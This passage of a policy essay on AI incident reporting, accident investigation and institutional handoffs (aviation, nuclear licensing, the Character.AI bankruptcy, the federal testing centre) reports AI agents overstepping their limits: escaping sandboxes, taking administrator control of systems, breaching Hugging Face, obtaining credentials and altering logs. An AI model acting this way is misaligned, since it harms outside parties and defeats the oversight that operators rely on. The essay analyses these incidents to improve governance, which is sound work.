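6. Pilot safe harbours, meaning limited legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the whole industry.

The change on training and internal use would close this year's most evident gap, because most of the known incidents happened in tests. Better attribution would directly help affected parties. Philadelphia's police could not have known that a language model wrote their tip, and Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents it had locked out.

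The proposal on near misses is the most disputed. The Forum had argued in May that a mandatory regime should use precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. It warned that important reports will get lost among trivial ones if the triggers are too broad, and that companies will interpret vague triggers differently. It would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. The Forum also fears that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can create a duty to report.

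When Anthropic scanned its transcripts after the Irregular incidents, the first pass produced about 2.3 million flags for every incident of the severity the company was looking for. A law that required a report for every automated flag would be useless, but GovAI's summary doesn't propose one. Near misses that a person has reviewed and confirmed are much rarer than flags.

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. US aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain events even if nobody is hurt, including an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls. For less serious slips, NASA runs a voluntary scheme on the regulator's behalf. It receives around 100,000 reports a year and removes the names from them. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime.

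A mandatory list for AI could include an agent reaching a system outside its test, obtaining credentials it was not given, or altering the logs its operator relies on. An engineer can recognise each of these without estimating how close it came to causing a catastrophe, which meets the Forum's demand for precision. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Under a 72-hour rule with that list, it would have had to report this by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. I doubt any agency would have acted in those three days, so the Forum is right that response capacity has to grow along with the duty to report.

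The Forum also worries that a short deadline forces companies to guess at causes. Lawmakers can solve this by asking for reports in stages. Under the EU Code, companies follow an initial report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, companies similarly give an early warning within 24 hours, which need only state that something has happened, then a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report after a month.

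### The White House reporting process

On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force's work includes reviewing how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to federal authorities, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

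Five days later, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip, the group said that developers must notify affected parties and fix the harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the report of the announcement did not specify how compliance would be checked or any penalty for failing to comply.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the group put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. NIST and two security agencies published their voluntary practices the next day. According to Hoefer, those practices provide channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies, while Michael's process is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks as well. A developer could therefore face two reporting channels with different definitions of an incident,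 and Michael's team should probably merge them.

On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This appears to conflict with the statement of 9 October. The most likely explanation seems to be that the earlier statement was a demand without a legal rule behind it. In the 17 October interview, Clayton also said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. Scott Kupor, the group's vice chair, wants the government to verify companies' claims rather than rely on what they report about themselves. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him saying officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us".

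The group has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. Until then, a developer that wants to comply with the federal demand has to decide for itself what counts as an incident.

### How air accident investigators use companies

A report gives an authority the developer's understanding of what happened. Someone else has to examine the evidence to check whether this is correct. Aviation has the most developed method of doing so with the help of the companies involved.

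In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil air accident. It determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, and the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. The NTSB is independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and cannot change a rule or ground an aircraft. Because it doesn't regulate, it can criticise the FAA, whose decisions have often contributed to the crash.

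The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only a few hundred staff, so it relies on a party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer, unions and others to supply technical experts, who join working groups led by its investigators. The FAA always takes part. If the manufacturer is Boeing, Boeing's engineers can explain how a system works, help read the system's data, see the facts their group collects and propose findings at the end.

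Under the rules, the parties cannot send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and they cannot publish information from the investigation without the board's permission. They also take no part in the analysis or in deciding the probable cause.

The NTSB enforces these limits. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, after Tesla released details of the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn. In June 2024, at a briefing for journalists, Boeing staff discussed the investigation of a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX. The board let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information that investigators were producing.

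Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating international aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and comment on the draft report, normally within 60 days. Their advisers may not disclose findings without the lead country's consent. Annex 13 states that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it keeps proceedings about blame separate.

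This does not guarantee agreement. Ethiopia led the investigation of the 737 MAX crash near Addis Ababa in 2019. When its final report appeared in December 2022, the NTSB published its own comments, objecting that Ethiopia had not properly included them in the report and had said too little about how the crew responded. Both sides had a stake in the findings, because Ethiopia owned the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft, but readers could compare the two accounts.

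The July review of OpenAI's agents had some of these features. Outside researchers read the transcripts and reached their own conclusions. But OpenAI invited them, and the agreed scope excluded what its staff had done with the earlier warnings. An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have set the scope, demanded the records from May and June, and compared Hugging Face's logs with OpenAI's. OpenAI's engineers would have helped interpret the transcripts but had no say in the conclusions.

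Aviation's standard recorders, which investigators know how to read, would be harder to copy, because each AI developer decides what to log and for how long. Even aviation sometimes loses important data. When the panel blew out in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Congress has since required recorders to keep 25 hours. GovAI's proposal on preserving data would do something similar for AI.

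Investigations can also be too slow. A major air accident investigation often takes more than a year, and in that time an AI developer may replace its model several times. Annex 13 partly solves this by calling for a preliminary report within 30 days and allowing investigators to issue urgent recommendations at any point. An AI investigator would probably need to rely on these much more than on the final report.

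### Candour, safe harbours and lawsuits

A useful incident report describes what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same account could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor, and companies know this. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and The Pulse of NH quotes a company spokesperson calling the suit "completely without merit". FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reports that the police are working with the city's law department on the false tip.

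Defenders of safe harbours argue that without protection, companies will write less down and investigate less thoroughly, since a company cannot be forced to disclose something it never looked for. Opponents argue that protection lets a company that has harmed someone avoid the consequences by disclosing what it did, even though the person harmed never agreed to this.

This year's events give each side a little support. Several developers disclosed incidents without any legal protection, so liability does not stop every developer from reporting. But the disclosures led to a lawsuit, a subpoena and hostile headlines, and nobody knows how many companies saw this and kept quiet. Liability probably did not cause most of the delay in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had not yet found the tip for most of that time. A safe harbour could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

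Legal pressure also produces information. Alabama's subpoena might show whether the OpenAI team that saw agents online in May told anyone, which is still unknown. A safe harbour that blocked subpoenas would have protected that information from disclosure.

As a compromise, US aviation law bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the NTSB's report on probable cause as evidence, but lets them use factual records and hire their own experts. Families of crash victims regularly win compensation. The pilots' reporting scheme likewise waives a penalty without removing anyone's right to sue. California's law gives a smaller protection of this kind by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

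An AI safe harbour could follow that division. A developer that reported within a few days of detection would escape fines for the reporting failure itself, and plaintiffs could not use its analysis of causes against it. Its logs would stay available to courts, and it would still owe compensation to anyone its agents harmed. The developer should lose this protection if it hid facts or destroyed records. The affected party would get an earlier warning and lose little, because it would keep everything it needs to bring a claim. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which is sensible because there is no direct evidence yet that AI companies would report more under a safe harbour.

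### Who approves a restart

So far the developers have decided for themselves when to resume paused work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training as well as its hacking tests. While the tests were stopped, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox. It then judged its new safeguards good enough to resume the tests. According to ITmedia, after the October disclosures Anthropic cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

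In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that OpenAI had held off on its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would hold off on comparable runs or deployments until METR completed its independent investigation. They also asked again who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, a question Anthropic had not answered.

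In aviation, a grounded aircraft can return to service before investigators publish their final report. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and cleared it in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had tested the changes and required new pilot training. Ethiopia published its final report on the crash two years later. European and Chinese regulators made their own decisions, and China took about a year longer than the FAA. Boeing had to prove to a regulator's satisfaction that it had fixed the known faults.

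No US agency has that role for AI. In Europe the Commission can restrict a model on the market, which could delay its return to sale but is not routine approval of a company's internal tests. Requiring government approval for every restarted test would also be excessive, since developers often stop and restart runs for ordinary reasons.

A narrower rule could apply when an agent has entered someone else's systems. Before the same model or a more capable one is put through such a test again, an outside evaluator would run a trial with unsolvable tasks, of the kind OpenAI could have run before its July restart. The developer would send the result to the affected party and to the agency that received the incident report.

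## When the responsible company or agency is replaced

A safety duty can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it when companies, agencies or laws change. For example, a developer can send its restart tests to an agency only while both exist. In 2026, a chatbot company with millions of users went bankrupt, and the US government's AI testing centre lost two directors and changed its name. The White House also urged Congress to set a single national standard for AI, which could end many state rules.

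### Nuclear power: consent before transfer

Nobody can take over a US reactor licence until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees in writing. The rule, in eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, covers both voluntary and involuntary transfers. It also covers indirect transfers, in which the licensee stays the same but someone else takes control of it, so neither a bankruptcy nor a merger of parent companies avoids the review. A court can give a buyer the right to possess a plant, but the buyer still needs the NRC's consent to hold the licence.

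The new holder of a reactor licence must supply as much evidence of its technical and financial fitness as a first-time applicant would. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* describes the checks. Reviewers assess whether the new holder has the expertise to run the plant, and the scope of that assessment depends on how much the staff and organisation will change. Unless the holder is a regulated utility, they examine its sources of revenue and its projected operating costs for five years. They check that it has insurance and can pay to dismantle the plant. They also rule out foreign control, so when a half-British company bought a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999, its American partner had to keep control of safety decisions.

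The company responsible for Palisades, a nuclear plant on Lake Michigan, has changed more than once. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades gets a key green light from NRC*, Entergy bought the plant from its original owner, Consumers Energy, in 2006. Entergy closed it in 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. The NRC approved the sale to Holtec in advance but planned to amend the licence only after the plant had permanently shut down and the sale had closed.

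To run the reactor, Holtec applied on 6 December 2023 to transfer the operating authority from its decommissioning company to another of its companies, Palisades Energy. Three campaign groups asked for a hearing in August 2024, and the Commission refused the request in April 2025. The NRC issued its *Order Approving Direct Transfer of Renewed Facility Operating License* (2025) on 24 July, more than 19 months after Holtec applied.

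The order named Palisades Energy as the operator in the existing licence and kept the licence's conditions. The new operator must follow the technical specifications, maintain plans for large fires and explosions, and carry out the approved security and cybersecurity plans. Another Holtec company remained the owner and kept the fund for dismantling the plant. The NRC restored permission to run the reactor and, with it, the emergency plan and the maintenance and inspection programmes from before the shutdown.

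The NRC asked every party to sign an amended indemnity agreement and return a copy as "proof of acceptance". The licence changed on the day the companies planned to close the deal, so the plant always had a named operator. The licence lasts until the NRC tells the holder in writing that it has ended, so a company cannot end its duties by abandoning the plant.

Palisades was an easy case in one respect, because the old and new operators belonged to the same group. The rule still applies to such transfers, and in March 2026 the NRC's *Order Approving Direct Transfer of License and Conforming Amendment* (2026) dealt with another one among Holtec companies. An approval shows that the new holder looked fit, but does not guarantee that it will run the plant well. The NRC can impose these requirements because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. The buyer of an AI company needs no licence,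 so no regulator has an automatic chance to check the buyer or carry conditions over.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and companions. According to a Justice Department filing cited in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), it has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend about two hours a day on it. Families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

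The sale splits Character.AI between two buyers. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* notes that the licence covers safety systems. Disney will also hire at least 60 employees, most of the workforce. The brand, apps and AI models go to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a venture fund called Octave backs the buyer. Other terms bring the $24.7 million cash bid to about $32 million. A bankruptcy judge must still approve both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around 31 December.

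Most of the staff who know the platform's faults are therefore going to one buyer and the platform to another. Railtrack was in a similar position when it kept the track and lost many of the engineers. Under the terms proposed in November, the only employee that Smirks and Pangs had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Smirks and Pangs may choose to hire others.

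The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denies that the sale is to a data buyer. User information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data are not transferred.

That exclusion covers only users whom the company has recorded as under 18. About 2.1 million US accounts belong to people who registered as minors, but the states suspect that the company has recorded other children as adults. The announcement also leaves open who will keep or delete the excluded records once the old company has no operations left. Parents may want their children's chats erased, while families who are suing may need them as evidence. An independent party should probably hold the records until the cases end.

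On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai's assets. They included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Three weeks later, the company filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract offered the assets "as is" and did not count a state investigation as a serious problem with them.

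On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They argued that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. They also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court, the states and the users had not. The terms announced nine days later excluded minors' accounts, so the objections may have had some effect.

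Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data when selling assets, while a notice on its website promised that it did not sell personal information for money. The bankruptcy judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to report on whether a sale would comply with the policy, users' opt-outs and the law.

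Neither bankruptcy law nor any other rule required Character.AI to give a buyer its safety test results, list of known faults or records of past incidents, or to transfer the staff who understood them. The attorneys general say the data on sale included risk scores for users the company had flagged, but nobody had to explain to the buyer how the company calculated them. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. Because this was voluntary, a new owner could try to reverse it. The states wanted terms to stop a purchaser from weakening existing safety measures, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*.

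Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but a promise in a press release is hard to enforce. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If the sale closes on schedule, the buyer will have had the platform for one day when those laws take effect.

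### One testing centre, three names

Government agencies can also change under a new administration. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its main work, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, stayed much the same. In 2026, after agencies were ordered to use the term "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

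| | AI Safety Institute, from 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated emphasis | Safety | Standards, innovation and national security | Same, with "super intelligence" in the title |
| Leadership | Own director | One director forced out within days, the next gone within months | Head of NIST as acting director |
| Agreements with developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | No announced change |
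| Published model assessments | Yes | Yes, until June 2026 | None by early November |
| Law establishing it | None | None | No known change |

The agreements survived the first renaming because the centre and the two developers renegotiated them, so both sides in effect accepted them again. The last row is the weakest. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, so a commerce secretary could rename, shrink or move it without asking Congress.

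Its leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the administration forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later.

In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's new order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that officials had the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Companies reviewed the order's framework in August, but publication had not resumed three months later.

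CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

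On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

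None of this is evidence that testing stopped. In June, people familiar with the matter said that the centre was still evaluating models internally. In October it helped write the federal practices for control incidents, which drew on its experience of running secure tests on frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. Testing may have slowed. The centre has lost leaders, and nobody has published a new count since the 40 evaluations announced in May.

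The evidence that the centre lost independence is stronger. Political officials removed a director, stopped the centre from publishing its reports and reportedly took over part of its management. Nobody has produced evidence that they changed a finding. But published results let outsiders notice a finding that looks wrong or a model that is missing, and that check ended in June whether or not officials changed anything.

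Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which is plausible. A formal move, with a published chain of command and published reports, could deliver those benefits, but an informal one makes it hard to establish later who told the staff what.

### If state rules end before federal ones work

A new law can also transfer a duty from one body to another. The states have resisted the administration's push for a single national standard. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a provision for such a standard in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A year later, 45 attorneys general backed the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act. This version lets states continue their own work,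 according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026).

The table compares the state checks with what the federal government had in place in early December 2026.

| Check | State rule | Federal counterpart | What would lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | California; New York from 1 January 2027 | A White House demand and voluntary guidance | Binding deadlines |
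| Publishing a safety framework | California and a few other states | The developers' September pledge | The duty to publish, and fines for breaking the framework |
| Protecting chatbot users | Four states from 1 January 2027 | Bills in Congress | Most rules written for chatbots |
| Investigating harm | State attorneys general | Federal agencies, under existing law | Depends on the wording |

The last row may matter most. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer-protection and privacy laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. A federal law that overrode any state rule "relating to" AI might end such cases, while one that overrode only AI-specific statutes would not affect them.

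The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators' power to demand documents has so far been more useful in this case than the reporting rule.

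Ending the state rules would remove disclosure and enforcement but leave testing as it was, because no state requires an outside test before release. Companies also have a reasonable complaint that they must follow several sets of rules with different deadlines. A single federal rule that worked would be better than the current patchwork.

A federal agency needs staff, forms, definitions and secure storage before it can handle reports, and the current federal reporting process is still being designed. If Congress ended the state duties on the day a bill passed, developers might have no binding reporting deadline for a year or more.

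Congress could follow the air traffic controllers' rule and end each state duty only after the federal agency had certified that it was receiving reports and able to act on them. California's law already has a similar provision, which lets the state designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if that rule is at least as strict. Developers would sometimes have to file two reports during the overlap, but the agencies could agree to accept the same form. State investigations already under way should continue under the old law so that a company cannot escape one by waiting.

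### A transfer checklist

The five questions for any handoff still apply when a company or an agency is replaced. But the outgoing organization may soon be unable to answer its successor's questions, so the two have to do more before it goes.

1. Agree on an overlap period. The old holder stays accountable until the new one has run every check at least once and both have compared the results.
2. Make an inventory of open findings. It should list known faults, incidents still under investigation, promised repairs with their dates, and each risk that someone decided to tolerate, with the reason.
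3. Preserve the logs and the test methods. A score means little to a successor who cannot rerun the test. Where a lawsuit or investigation is open, an independent custodian should keep a copy.
4. Get a renewed acceptance from each counterpart. Evaluators, hosts, deployers and regulators should all confirm in writing whom they now deal with, as the parties at Palisades did.
5. Name a holder for old models still in use. Someone has to receive fault reports and have the power to withdraw the model.

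The overlap is the hardest item in a bankruptcy because the seller can't afford it. At the rate Character.AI was losing money in October, running the whole platform for one more month would cost about a third of the cash price. Keeping only a few key people is much cheaper. Legal Reader's figures imply that Disney will pay the staff it hires roughly $1 million a year each, so lending four of them to the buyer for a month would cost about $333,000, slightly less than the $350,000 fee that Character.AI proposed to pay its first bidder if someone else won.

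The same list would help the federal testing centre. The centre should keep its open findings and test methods in a records system that stays with it when three senior officials move offices. Each of the five developers should know who may now receive its unreleased models, and on whose instructions. A law giving the centre a permanent home would make this easier, but the Commerce Department could write the list without one.

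Old models are easy to forget in a sale because the contract is mostly about the future. If no one will accept responsibility for a model that the seller hosts, the seller should shut it down after giving deployers time to switch to another model. If the model's weights are public, someone can still maintain a list of its faults and a working address for reports. Disney and the new platform owner will soon both use Character.AI's technology, while the company that built it disappears. Each should know in advance whom to tell at the other if it finds a dangerous flaw in the code they share.
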